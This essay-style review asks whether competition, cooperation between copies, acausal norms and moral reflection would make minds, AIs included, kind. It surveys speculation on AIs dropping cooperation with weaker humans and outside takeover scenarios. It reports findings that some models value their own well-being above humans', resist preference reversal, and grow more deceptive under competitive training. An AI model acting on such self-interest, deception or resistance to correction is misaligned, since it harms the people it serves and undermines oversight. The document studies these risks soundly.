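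## Does living among other minds make kindness pay?

A mind that is unmoved by others' agony may still have to live among them. If helping others benefits selfish minds, they will learn to help. If kind minds survive and multiply more than unkind ones, most minds could end up kind, even if no argument or feeling ever persuaded them to be. Goal preservation may explain why minds keep their values, but it protects unkind values as firmly as kind ones. Competition might explain why the values that last would be kind.

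### Relatives and copies

It might seem that evolution would eliminate any gene that makes an animal help others at its own expense. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained why it sometimes doesn't. Relatives often carry the same gene, so the gene can spread through the relatives that the animal helps. Under Hamilton's rule, helping spreads when

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is what the helper loses and *b* is what the other animal gains, both counted in offspring. The relatedness *r* is roughly the chance that the other animal inherited the same copy of the gene.

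Suppose a bird can give up one chick of her own so that another bird raises three more. If the other bird is her full sister, *r* is 1/2, so a gene for helping gains 1.5 and loses 1, and helping spreads. If the other bird is a first cousin, *r* is 1/8 and the gain is only 0.375, so helping dies out. For an unrelated bird, *r* is zero, and no benefit is large enough to make helping spread.

An organism can help its relatives without feeling anything for them. Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) gives the example of bacteria that live in long chains. About one cell in ten kills itself to supply the rest with nitrogen, presumably without any affection for them.

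A program and its exact copy have a relatedness of 1, so copies should help each other whenever the help benefits the recipient even slightly more than it harms the helper. Machines that multiply by copying might therefore become extremely generous within their own lineage, which doesn't include humans. Hendrycks points out that we are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we wouldn't like AIs to treat us as we treat cows. He expects competition between groups to limit kindness in a similar way. Chimpanzees help members of their own troop and attack other troops without mercy, and AIs would have little reason to include humans in their group unless humans made it stronger.

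The essay *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* draws a much more hopeful conclusion from biology. It presents cooperation as the normal result of growing complexity, and compares a paperclip maximiser to a cancer cell that has stopped working for the body. But the cells of a healthy body are almost genetically identical, and Hamilton's rule favours helping most strongly between close relatives. Cooperation between cells also doesn't make an animal kind to others, since a tiger's cells work together when it hunts deer.

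### Partners who can retaliate

Unrelated minds can also have a reason to help each other if they expect to meet again. Economists and biologists usually explain this with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two traders exchange sealed boxes, and each can fill their box with goods or leave it empty. If both are honest, each gains 3 points. If both cheat, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 5 and the honest trader gains 0.

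When two traders deal only once, each gains more by cheating, whatever the other does. A trader who cheats gains 5 instead of 3 if the other is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Two self-interested traders will therefore both cheat and gain 1 each, although they would have gained 3 each if both had been honest.

Now suppose that after each exchange there is a chance *δ* of another, and that a trader who has been cheated will cheat in every later exchange. If you are always honest, you can expect

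3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3/(1 − *δ*).

If you cheat, you get 5 now and 1 in every later exchange, or 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*) in all. Honesty is at least as good when

*δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With a 90 per cent chance of another exchange, honesty is worth 30 and cheating 14, but with a 20 per cent chance, honesty is worth 3.75 and cheating 5.25.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod held computer tournaments of this game around 1980, using the same payoffs. The winner was a simple program called tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Repeating the game makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. No strategy is best against every opponent, and two minds that each expect the other to cheat can go on cheating forever.

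The reason to cooperate also depends on the partner's power to retaliate. Suppose your partner is so weak that she has to keep sending goods whatever you do. Cheating then gains you 5 in every exchange, for a total of 5/(1 − *δ*), while honesty still gains you 3/(1 − *δ*). Cheating is better for every value of *δ*, and its advantage grows as the relationship gets longer.

There are also cases in between. Let *p* be what you gain in each exchange after your partner has turned against you. You then have a reason to be honest only if *δ*, the chance of another exchange, is at least 2/(5 − *p*). This threshold is the original 0.5 when *p* is 1, and it rises to about 0.67 when *p* is 2 and 0.8 when *p* is 2.5. Once *p* reaches 3, you do as well without your partner's goodwill as with it, and you have no reason to be honest if there is any chance that this exchange is the last.

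Hendrycks expects something like this to happen between humans and AIs. An AI about as capable as a person might gain from trading favours with us, but a far more capable one would gain very little. He notes that people seldom cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to give us.

Reputation can protect the weak. If every other trader refuses to deal with someone who cheats a helpless partner, *p* falls again and honesty becomes the better strategy. But the other traders need a reason to refuse. They may care about the victim for her own sake, in which case somebody was already kind, or they may worry that the cheater will cheat them too. People don't always reason this way, though. Few of us would turn down a reliable plumber because he eats beef, and a mind could likewise be honest with its equals and merciless to everyone else.

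### Could competition make machines kind?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) made a hopeful case for competition among AIs in a talk at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego. Many people fear that if one AI takes over, its values will decide everything. Millidge considered a future with trillions of AIs, none of which could dominate the rest. The usual prediction is that AIs, which can copy themselves quickly, would multiply until there were barely enough resources for all of them, and any AI that spent resources on something other than survival and growth would lose out.

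Millidge answered that this sort of competition made our own ancestors kind. A band of people who help each other is much stronger than the same people fighting alone, so evolution favoured affection and friendship. Bands are vulnerable to members who take without giving, so evolution also favoured anger at cheats, and envy of anyone who might grow too powerful to restrain. People later turned these drives into ideas they could teach, such as honour, duty and charity. Millidge considers liberalism one of these ideas, because it lets people who disagree work together instead of fighting.

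This account makes kindness depend much less on accidents than Yudkowsky and Soares's history of human feeling does. Millidge points out that pets plainly have something like affection, and that cooperation has evolved many times in unrelated species. Societies of AIs might therefore develop similar values for similar reasons.

He also doubts that competition makes everything alike. Plankton compete fiercely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced all the others. When a species spreads, other species gain by specialising against it, and its success creates new openings. This is a good reason to expect variety, but variety includes parasites such as tapeworms, so we can't infer from it how many of the different minds would be kind.

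Millidge says that cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions, and he describes how AIs might fail to meet them. One condition is that the minds have roughly equal power. He thinks a mind can be more powerful than any other and still be weaker than all the others combined. If one AI has 10 units of power and twenty others have 1 each, the twenty can restrain it together, but not if it grows to 30. The coalition also has little reason to include members who add almost nothing. If all the humans on Earth contributed a thousandth of a unit between them, the twenty AIs wouldn't need them.

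AIs may also be able to read each other's internal states, so that none of them could plan a betrayal in secret. Cooperation would become much easier, but there would be less need for honour or for indignation at cheats. Millidge isn't sure this would be a loss. A society in which betrayal is impossible might be a very good one, but its members wouldn't need to care about each other to get along.

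AIs might merge instead of trading. Millidge suggests that a merged mind would combine the values of its component minds, so it would have to offer each of them something they cared about. He hopes that only broadly appealing values could spread this way. One commenter on the talk pointed out that minds could merge without sharing any values. If a paperclip maximiser has 99 per cent of the bargaining power and a staple maximiser has 1 per cent, the merged mind can give paperclips a weight of 0.99 and staples a weight of 0.01. Both may be better off than if they had fought, but a being with no bargaining power gets a weight of zero.

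Long lives have mixed effects on the incentive to be kind. A mind that expects to deal with the same neighbours for a million years has a lot to lose by cheating them, and it may never know which deal will be the last, when cheating would be safe. But immortal minds can also pursue a single goal for all that time. Humans trade easily because they want many things in different amounts. A mind that wants only paperclips and a mind that wants only staplers have far fewer ways to help each other.

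The last of these conditions concerns how much a mind can calculate. Millidge thinks rules such as "thou shalt not steal" are shortcuts. Stealing usually ends badly, and people can't work out every case in advance, so they do better by refusing to steal at all. A mind with enough computing power could work out every case. It might cooperate almost always, perhaps always, but only because it had calculated that betrayal wasn't yet to its advantage.

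### Cooperation without friendship

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that Millidge had treated real friendship and instrumental cooperation as the same thing. Byrnes doesn't think it makes much difference whether someone who is friendly only for the benefits works out each day that friendliness is useful, or worked it out long ago and made it a habit.

Byrnes's reason is that people easily drop habits that are no longer useful. As a child he learned to ask his parents for lifts, and he stopped almost immediately when this was no longer useful. He used one kind of appointment calendar for five years, then switched to another after a moment's thought. An ally who is loyal only out of habit may take slightly longer to think of betraying you, but he will do it once it benefits him. Byrnes wants real friendship to exist in the distant future, and he doesn't value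 cooperation that is merely useful.

Evolution turned useful cooperation into real friendship at least once, in ancestors who couldn't calculate their genetic interests. A mother who loves her child protects him even when nobody is watching, which helps her pass on her genes. But a mind that plans well can protect whatever is worth protecting without loving it. To show that competition leads to kindness, defenders of Millidge's argument need to explain why capable planners would acquire the feeling as well as the behaviour.

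One possible reason is that other minds can tell sincere loyalty from calculated loyalty. If AIs can inspect each other's goals, they may refuse to rely on an ally whose loyalty depends on a calculation. Bostrom suggested that a mind might then change its final values to win their trust. So although inspection makes honour unnecessary, it could produce sincere loyalty. But the partners would only need to see loyalty to themselves, and they might even prefer an ally who used no resources to help anyone else.

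Byrnes also rejected the idea that any natural force systematically produces goodness. Millidge largely agreed, replying that competition doesn't always produce goodness but did in human evolution, and that cooperation may be a fairly large attractor. He then conceded that "this cooperation doesn't have to involve humans", and that it might not resemble what we think of as good values. This concession greatly weakens the argument that all minds end up kind, because kindness has to reach outsiders and the weak, and the selection Millidge describes favors minds that help those who can help them back.

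Another commenter pointed to how humans have treated other animals. Humans became cooperative with people of similar power, but they also run slaughterhouses. A different commenter compared a society of machines to a society of corporations. Corporations have useful reputations, agreements and alliances, but nobody cares about a corporation for its own sake, and a world with only corporations in it would be dead.

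### What else competition might reward

Millidge was partly answering *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), in which the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes competition that forces everyone to give up what they love. He calls it Moloch, after an ancient god to whom people were said to sacrifice children. He imagines rats that reach an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. Their numbers grow until food is scarce. Then some rats give up art to spend more time looking for food, and their descendants replace the artists.

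Alexander thinks that spare resources, physical limits and coordination hold such traps back, and that technology will weaken all three. Machines that copy themselves in minutes can quickly use up spare resources, and minds that can edit themselves could remove a love of art that their bodies and brains would once have made permanent.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* answers that the outcome changes if people are 95 per cent selfish instead of completely selfish. This is reasonable for human societies, where a little goodwill can keep a useful agreement going. It is less reassuring over very long periods, because the unselfish 5 per cent is also a trait that competition may reduce.

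Alexander's rats lose their pleasures but might still help each other find food. Bostrom described a bleaker possibility ten years earlier, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines minds that run on computers and can replace any part of themselves with a more efficient program. They first replace the parts that do arithmetic, then the parts that plan, and eventually nothing conscious remains. In another of his scenarios, the minds work all the time and never have fun. He suggests that humour, art and play may have survived in humans partly because they show others how healthy and clever we are. Minds that could prove their abilities with less effort, using something like a certificate, might no longer need such displays.

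Enjoyment could survive if it made minds work better. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, asks whether digital copies of human workers would suffer or enjoy their work under intense competition. He warns against answering by imagining how we would feel if we had to work constantly and never saw our families again. An owner who could edit these workers' feelings would choose whichever mood got the most work done, which might be cheerful absorption or anxiety. Competition would favour workers who felt nothing if they were the most productive.

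The 2026 essay against strong orthogonality predicts that a different kind of mind would win, one that values intelligence for its own sake. It argues that means tend to become ends. The human urge to explore the next valley grew into mapping the cosmic microwave background, and the wish for status led some people to ruin their lives over chess. In a close race, a paperclip maximiser might lose its lead because it would have to reinterpret "paperclip" as its understanding of physics changed. Even after defeating its rivals, a mind would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't yet model.

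Reinterpreting its goal may take a maximiser little work, though, because it could put off deciding what counts as a paperclip until it had finished competing. Selection for capability also wouldn't obviously favour a *love* of intelligence. Competition harsh enough to remove a taste for paperclips should remove a taste for useless thought too, since a mind that loved thinking might spend a decade on a beautiful theorem while its rival built another factory.

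Kind minds could also gather resources first and act on their values later. In a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith described the assumption that a mind with good values can copy whatever its rivals do. Under it, a utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser would gather resources in exactly the same way and differ only in how they finally used them. If the assumption holds, kindness has no built-in disadvantage.

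Suppose two minds each grow by 10 per cent a year when they reinvest everything. If the kind one spends a tenth of its gains on helping beings who can't repay it, it grows by 9 per cent. After a century the selfish mind is about two and a half times as large, and after a thousand years it is more than 9,000 times as large. If the kind mind puts off all its help until the competition is over, it grows as fast as the selfish one. But people who need help now can't wait a thousand years, and during that time they would have trouble telling the two minds apart. A kind mind that refuses to hurt bystanders also gives up strategies that its rival can use.

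Even a mind willing to wait may lose to what Carlsmith calls "locusts", minds that care only about consuming resources and spreading as fast as possible. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, which a paperclip maximiser wouldn't do because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips. Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay doesn't separate this problem clearly enough from ordinary arms races. Both sides in an arms race would prefer to spend less on weapons, so they have a reason to make an agreement if they can enforce it, but locusts want nothing that would make them slow down.

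How serious this is depends partly on whether physics makes defence easier than attack in space. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that it does at about 80 per cent. If so, kind minds could hold what they had already settled, and the commenter estimated that leaving the locusts alone would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value on average. If defence is not easier, someone would have to stop the locusts, and Carlsmith worries that a power able to do this everywhere might itself become oppressive.

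All these predictions depend on who or what does the selecting. Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees that natural selection favors selfishness and a drive for dominance, because organisms compete for the same food and mates. But he argues that people select language models for usefulness, which produces systems that are submissive, even sycophantic, and have no drive for dominance. If humans kept choosing which AIs to copy, AIs that helped humans would be much more likely to be copied.

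However, people can choose only on the basis of what they notice. In an example from Alexander, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Moloch Hasn't Won*, coffee growers discover a pesticide that raises their yield but makes their customers sick. The customers don't know, so the growers who use it outcompete the others. Batu El and James Zou found a similar pattern in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) when they trained language models to compete for simulated audiences. In one task, a 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Selection by humans therefore favours AIs that seem helpful, and it would stop protecting us if AIs began to choose their own successors.

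### Norms among minds that never meet

So far, minds have cooperated because they could affect one another. Some writers argue that a mind can also have a reason to cooperate with minds too distant for it ever to contact. If so, even a mind that ruled its whole region of space would have others to cooperate with.

Suppose you play the trading game once against an exact copy of yourself in an identical room. You are both deterministic, so you will make the same choice. You will either both be honest and get 3 each, or both cheat and get 1 each, so you can't get 5 while your copy gets 0. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that good reasoners should see this and cooperate, and he called such reasoning superrationality.

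Honesty can be the better choice even if the other player isn't a perfect copy of you. Let *q* be the chance that the other player makes the same choice as you, whichever choice you make. Honesty is worth 3*q* on average, and cheating is worth *q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 4*q*. Honesty is better when 3*q* > 5 − 4*q*, so *q* must be more than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. *Multiverse-wide cooperation in a nutshell* (Gloor, 2017) argues that two minds that follow the same method in very similar situations are unlikely to reach opposite conclusions.

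Caspar Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, applies this to the whole of reality. If the universe is vast enough, it probably contains many civilisations whose members reason much as we do, and some of them care about what happens in places they will never visit. If a distant civilisation cares about preserving old languages, and we can easily preserve ours, then doing so for its sake is evidence that similar minds elsewhere are taking our values into account. Oesterheld thinks we can find at least weak evidence about what such minds value. He concludes that we should encourage cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection here, and ensure that our more intelligent descendants take part in this cooperation.

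Many philosophers reject the first step because they think you should choose by asking what your action will *cause*. Your honesty doesn't cause your copy to be honest, and you will get more by cheating whatever the copy does. Someone who accepts this has no reason to cooperate with distant minds. Supporters of correlated cooperation answer that people who reason as they do predictably end up with 3, while the others end up with 1.

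A mind can know this and still doubt that it resembles any mind that could help it. It might share its decision method with a billion distant minds that are only starting out, but with very few that already rule a galaxy. Once it knows its own position, it may learn less from its own choice about what minds in other positions will choose. The mind also has to care about what happens far away, because a tyrant who wants only to enjoy his own palace gains nothing if a distant civilisation builds him another one.

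Cooperation requires fewer assumptions when minds can examine each other. Mihaly Barasz and colleagues (2014), including Christiano and Yudkowsky, designed programs that play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. One program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and two copies of it do cooperate. Another program also checks whether its opponent would cooperate with a program that always cheats. It cooperates with sensible partners but cheats any program that cooperates with everyone. The researchers consider this an improvement because such a program would cooperate even when cheated.

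Predicting a distant mind in such detail would usually be impossible. In *Acausal Normalcy* (2023), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that distant minds are therefore more likely to settle on simple general norms than on specific trades. "Acausal" means that the minds influence each other's choices only by reasoning about one another. To guess which norms others would expect, a mind could look for rules that nearly any society finds useful. Critch thinks respect for boundaries is a good candidate, since boundaries exist at many scales, including cell membranes, farm fences and national borders. If each mind expects others like it to respect boundaries as long as it does too, each has a reason to respect them.

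A mind can respect boundaries without being kind. A powerful mind could leave a planet alone while everyone on it died of a disease that the mind knew how to cure. It could also decide that an ant hill's boundary doesn't matter.

Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) gives such norms more authority. He suggests there may be a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences or agreements largely determine what happens on the biggest scales. The host might consist of advanced civilisations, gods, or whoever runs our world if we live in a simulation. Bostrom thinks we may have both moral and selfish reasons to build AIs that follow the host's norms and become good cosmic citizens. He doesn't assume that those norms put humans first, and he warns that it may be arrogant for newcomers like us to insist on our own norms.

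Beings with nothing to offer can't take part in these bargains. A chicken doesn't make choices that correlate with a superintelligence's choices in any useful way, and it has no distant territory in which to return a favour. It can still benefit if someone with bargaining power cares about chickens and asks for their protection as part of the deal. But then its safety depends on whether some minds are already kind, and on how much those minds own.

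Uncertainty about rank gives a mind a more direct reason to include the weak. A mind stronger than its neighbours may still meet a stronger one, or may already be living in that mind's simulation. If it spares weaker minds, this may be evidence that stronger minds of a similar kind will spare it. Suppose it loses 1 unit of value by sparing its neighbours and would gain 100 by being spared. Suppose also that there is a 20 per cent chance that a stronger mind has power over it, and that sparing its neighbours makes it 10 percentage points more confident that such a mind would spare it. The expected gain is 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2 units, which is more than the 1 unit it loses.

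This is the best reason that either kind of cooperation gives a selfish mind to protect the helpless. With the same numbers, though, mercy is no longer in the mind's interest once the chance that a stronger mind has power over it falls below 10 per cent. A mind that was sure no other was stronger would have no such reason. The reasoning also leaves open who counts as weaker. A superintelligence might spare any species capable of building a superintelligence, or any that can understand an agreement, or anything that feels pain. Stronger minds could follow any of these norms towards it, and a mind that wanted to give up as little as possible would choose a norm that protected itself but nothing weaker.

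Humans haven't drawn the line much lower. John Rawls asked people to choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they would have in it. Hendrycks observes that people who try this rarely consider that they might be a cow.

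## Do the minds we can observe converge as they learn and reflect?

No one has observed a superintelligence exploring possible values, but researchers have partly measured what happens to the values of people and language models as they learn, encounter new arguments and influence one another. If knowledge and reflection tend to make minds agree or become kinder, some sign of this might already be visible.

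### What agreement could show

The minds we can study are all related. Humans share ancestors and have similar brains, and language models learn from much the same books and websites, most of which people wrote. When two such minds agree, reflection may have brought them together, or they may have started close together. Reflection might also lead to the same values only from starting points like theirs, in which case their agreement would be evidence of local convergence but almost no evidence about minds that started elsewhere.

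Shared values among human societies are only weak evidence for global convergence, because the societies have a common origin. Suppose you give global convergence a 20 per cent chance of being true, and you think human societies have a 95 per cent chance of sharing many values if it is true and a 90 per cent chance if it is false. Learning that they do share many values should then raise your 20 per cent to only about 21 per cent. Aliens who shared our values would be much better evidence. If you thought aliens had a 95 per cent chance of sharing our values with global convergence and only a 5 per cent chance without it, learning that they did would raise your 20 per cent to about 83 per cent.

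Disagreement among humans is more informative. If humans, who have so much in common, don't come to agree when they reflect, we have less reason to expect agreement among minds that have nothing in common. A defender of convergence can still reply that humans haven't reflected for long enough.

### Shared rules in sixty societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for moral values that every human society holds. They think morality is a collection of solutions to the problems of living together, so they predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting property.

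To test this, they used anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies from six parts of the world, including the Maasai, the Copper Inuit and the Highland Scots. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about morals and customs from 603 sources. Two of the researchers judged whether each paragraph showed people treating any of the seven behaviours as good or bad, and someone who didn't know the hypothesis then checked the relevant paragraphs. This produced 962 judgements, and in 961 of them people approved of the behaviour. The exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, who were said to admire open theft because it showed the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs showed the Chuuk approving of respect for property.

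Respect for property appeared in 54 of the 60 societies and helping relatives in 47, but dividing disputed goods fairly appeared in only 9. Curry and colleagues think values were often missing because anthropologists hadn't written about them, since societies with longer descriptions tended to have more of the seven.

Much of this impressive agreement isn't about kindness. Returning injuries includes taking revenge, and helping one's group includes favouring its members and going to war for it. A society could approve of all seven behaviours and still massacre its neighbours. The researchers did find plenty of praise for generosity and sharing, but they mostly left it out because they often couldn't tell whether people were praising generosity towards relatives, friends or people in general. That distinction is essential because the convergence argument works only if kindness extends to outsiders.

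The researchers also couldn't measure how strongly people held each value, but their impression was that societies ranked the values differently. Some put family before the wider group, and others did the reverse. In some, people had an overwhelming duty to take revenge, while in others keeping the peace within the group mattered more. Two societies that share every value on the list could therefore give opposite advice to a man whose neighbour has murdered his cousin.

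Curry and colleagues explain the agreement by shared circumstances. Every society has children to raise and quarrels to settle, so it needs rules about both. This supports the idea that living among others produces cooperation, but not that reflection does. A mind without relatives or rivals might not need most of the rules on the list.

Reflection can lead people away from such widely shared values. In a published comment on the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom mentions utilitarian friends who deny that kinship has any special moral weight. Bloom also doubts that cooperation explains all of morality, since people everywhere have moral concerns about sex and how others treat the dead.

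Circumstances also seem to affect how people judge hard cases. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. People everywhere found some sacrifices more acceptable than others, in the same order, but the strength of these preferences varied a lot between countries. People were more likely to reject the sacrifice in places where it is hard to leave old relationships and form new ones, perhaps because refusing to sacrifice someone makes you look like a loyal friend.

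### What happens to people who reflect for a living?

Moral philosophers have spent more time than almost anyone examining rival values. In late 2020, researchers invited 7,685 professional philosophers to answer a questionnaire about their views, and 1,785 did. On the main theories of ethics, 37 per cent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from what a good person would be like. Another 32 per cent favoured deontology, which starts from duties and rights, and 31 per cent favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Some chose more than one.

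The philosophers agreed more about some practical questions, such as the death penalty, which about 75 per cent thought impermissible. Only 13 per cent said they would enter a machine that gave them a lifetime of wonderful simulated experiences, and a similar share thought a person's well-being consists only of how their experiences feel. A majority, 53 per cent, preferred the view that several things make a life go well. Most lists of such things include pleasure, so these philosophers could still value enjoyment.

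Some of the philosophers had answered many of the same questions eleven years earlier, in 2009. On most questions, the balance of opinion among them shifted by less than 2 percentage points between the surveys. Support for consequentialism fell by about 4 points, and support for virtue ethics rose by about 4. Individual changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out, but the group wasn't moving quickly towards one theory.

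Eleven years is a short time, and academic philosophy rewards disagreement. The three theories also have a lot in common. For example, followers of all three would pull a drowning child out of a pond. So the survey counts against the claim that reflection gives people the same values, but much less against the claim that it gives them values that include kindness. The survey can't show that reflection produced the kindness, though, because these people presumably cared about drowning children before they studied philosophy.

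If reflection makes people kinder, we might expect ethicists to behave better than their colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, describe several possible results of moral reflection. It might reveal moral truths and so improve behaviour, or reveal them without changing behaviour. It might change neither opinions nor behaviour. Or people might use it to justify what they wanted to do anyway, and behave worse as a result.

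The two philosophers then compared ethicists with other professors in many ordinary situations. When they sent professors emails that seemed to come from students, ethicists answered 62 per cent, other philosophers 59 per cent and professors in other subjects 58 per cent. These differences could easily be due to chance. Ethicists voted as often as the others. At conferences, ethicists were no quieter in the audience and no more likely to take away their used cups. Ethics books were more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from university libraries.

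In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) combined 17 such measures. With each measure weighted equally, ethicists fell short of the standard 30.1 per cent of the time and other philosophers 31.0 per cent. The difference is small enough to be chance.

Ethicists did hold stricter opinions. Sixty per cent of them thought it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors in other subjects. But 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the other professors. Ethicists were more likely to say they ate no mammals at all, so their opinions may have had some effect.

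Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019) describes a survey in which Philipp Schönegger and a colleague asked 417 professors in German-speaking countries similar questions. They found the same pattern on most issues. The main exception was again meat, which ethicists reported eating less often.

These results fit the externalist view that people can sincerely accept a moral claim without changing how they act. They can't rule out that reflection helps, since ethicists might have been worse than average before they studied ethics. Leaving a cup behind is also a poor test of whether someone cares about others. An experiment that assigns people to reflect on a particular question gives better evidence.

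*Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment of this kind with 1,332 students. Some read an article about the ethics of eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes, and the rest did the same with an article about charitable giving. The researchers had campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52 per cent of the larger purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45 per cent among the students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52 per cent among the others. A follow-up with 730 students, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, found the effect again.

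This is the best human evidence here that examining a moral question can change what people do, and the change benefited animals, which are weak and can't return the favour. Meat purchases fell by about one in seven. But something other than argument may have caused the change. Students could also watch a video, and they talked to classmates who might disapprove of eating meat. The researchers say it is unclear which part of the class made the difference. The experiment also doesn't show whether equally skilful arguments for eating meat would have led students to eat more. If so, the change depended on what they happened to read, and more reflection could have taken them in either direction.

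### Has moral concern widened?

Many people believe that humans have gradually come to care about more beings, first their family and tribe, then their nation, and eventually everyone, including animals. If so, centuries of argument and learning might be leading humans towards kindness.

One way to test this is to examine what people wrote. *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern* (Leach, 2023) found that words for people, animals and the environment became more closely associated with words of moral concern over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The study represented each word by a list of numbers, based on the words that tend to appear near it. If writers start to mention animals in the same sort of sentence as compassion or protection, the numbers for those words become more alike.

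By contrast, word counts from 15 million books published between 1800 and 2000 in English, French, Spanish, German and Italian show that the language of universal moral concern became substantially rarer. Both results could be correct, since people might write about morality less often but mention animals more when they do. Words are also an uncertain guide to behaviour, because a society can publish many sympathetic books about pigs while building factory farms for them.

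In the word counts, words about reason tended to rise and fall with words about universal morality, but also with words about loyalty to one's own community. This is only a correlation, but it gives no clear sign that a culture that talks more about reason comes to care about outsiders in particular.

Since 1981, survey teams have interviewed about 406,000 people in 76 countries, using many of the same questions. On 27 of 40 questions about values, countries moved further apart. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan. Some of the largest gaps opened over tolerance, including whether homosexuality and divorce can be justified. But neighbouring countries became more alike.

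These four decades brought cheap travel, more schooling and the internet, which made it far easier for people to learn about other ways of life. Yet national values did not converge. This shows that better access to information isn't enough to produce agreement, even within one species. We can't tell from this what reflection would do, because learning about a value is not the same as reflecting on whether to adopt it.

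According to *The Narrowing Circle (Gwern)*, some groups have gained moral standing while others have lost it or seen it rise and fall. For instance, many societies once thought they had serious duties to their dead ancestors, and would consider us shockingly negligent. If we call this change progress because we don't think the dead can be hurt, we are judging it by our own values, and people at almost any point in history could have done the same.

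### Do larger models want the same things?

Researchers can also look for convergence in language models, by asking models of different sizes thousands of identical questions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each model which of two events it would prefer, then repeated the question with the order reversed in case the model tended to pick whichever came first.

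From the answers they estimated how much each model valued each event. In their calculation, event *x* has an average value *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))),

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal bell curve. If *x* is worth 1 on average, *y* is worth 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model will choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

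More capable models gave more consistent answers. The largest models hardly ever preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. More capable models also had more similar preferences, including across different developers. Taken alone, this result might suggest that intelligence leads minds to the same values.

Mazeika and colleagues suspect a simpler cause, that the models learned from overlapping data. Networks of this size also come to represent the world in similar ways, and perhaps their preferences become similar too. A better test of convergence would be to train large models on separate datasets, some with no human opinions about right and wrong, and see whether the models still came to agree.

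Models with very similar preferences overall can still disagree about important things. The researchers compared models using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of values match in their proportions and −1 when they are exact opposites. Suppose two models rate each of the 500 events as either +1 or −1. If they disagree only on five events in which somebody suffers, their similarity is still 0.98.

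Most people would not welcome some of the preferences the researchers found. They asked models about different numbers of lives in different countries, and used the answers to work out how many lives in one country a model would exchange for a life in another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of certain people. The same model may deny valuing one nationality over another if someone asks it directly.

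More encouragingly, larger models tended to dislike outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion more strongly, though a few capable models were exceptions. But larger models also disliked having their preferences reversed, especially their strong preferences. This looks a little like goal preservation, although the researchers didn't find the models resisting such changes. If the pattern continued, more capable minds would be less willing to adopt new values, and those that began with unkind values might keep them.

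There are reasons to be cautious about all these preferences. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't answer that both options were terrible or that they had no view. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, even the largest models named the option they had seemed to value most only a little over 60 per cent of the time.

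The researchers also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its political bias fell, even in situations it hadn't been trained on. This is encouraging for people who want to influence a model's values, but it also suggests that the values models share depend on what developers train them on, since a different assembly could have produced different values just as easily.

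### Drifting towards bliss or hostility

An experiment by Anthropic comes closer to letting minds explore freely. The system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), a public report on the model's abilities and risks, describes 200 conversations in which two copies of the model talked to each other with no task to do. In nearly all of them, the copies began to discuss consciousness. They then usually drifted into expressions of gratitude, cosmic unity and joy, and some conversations ended in strings of emoji or near silence. Anthropic hadn't deliberately trained the model to do this. Similar drift occurred in about 13 per cent of longer test conversations in which the model had a role or task, sometimes a harmful one.

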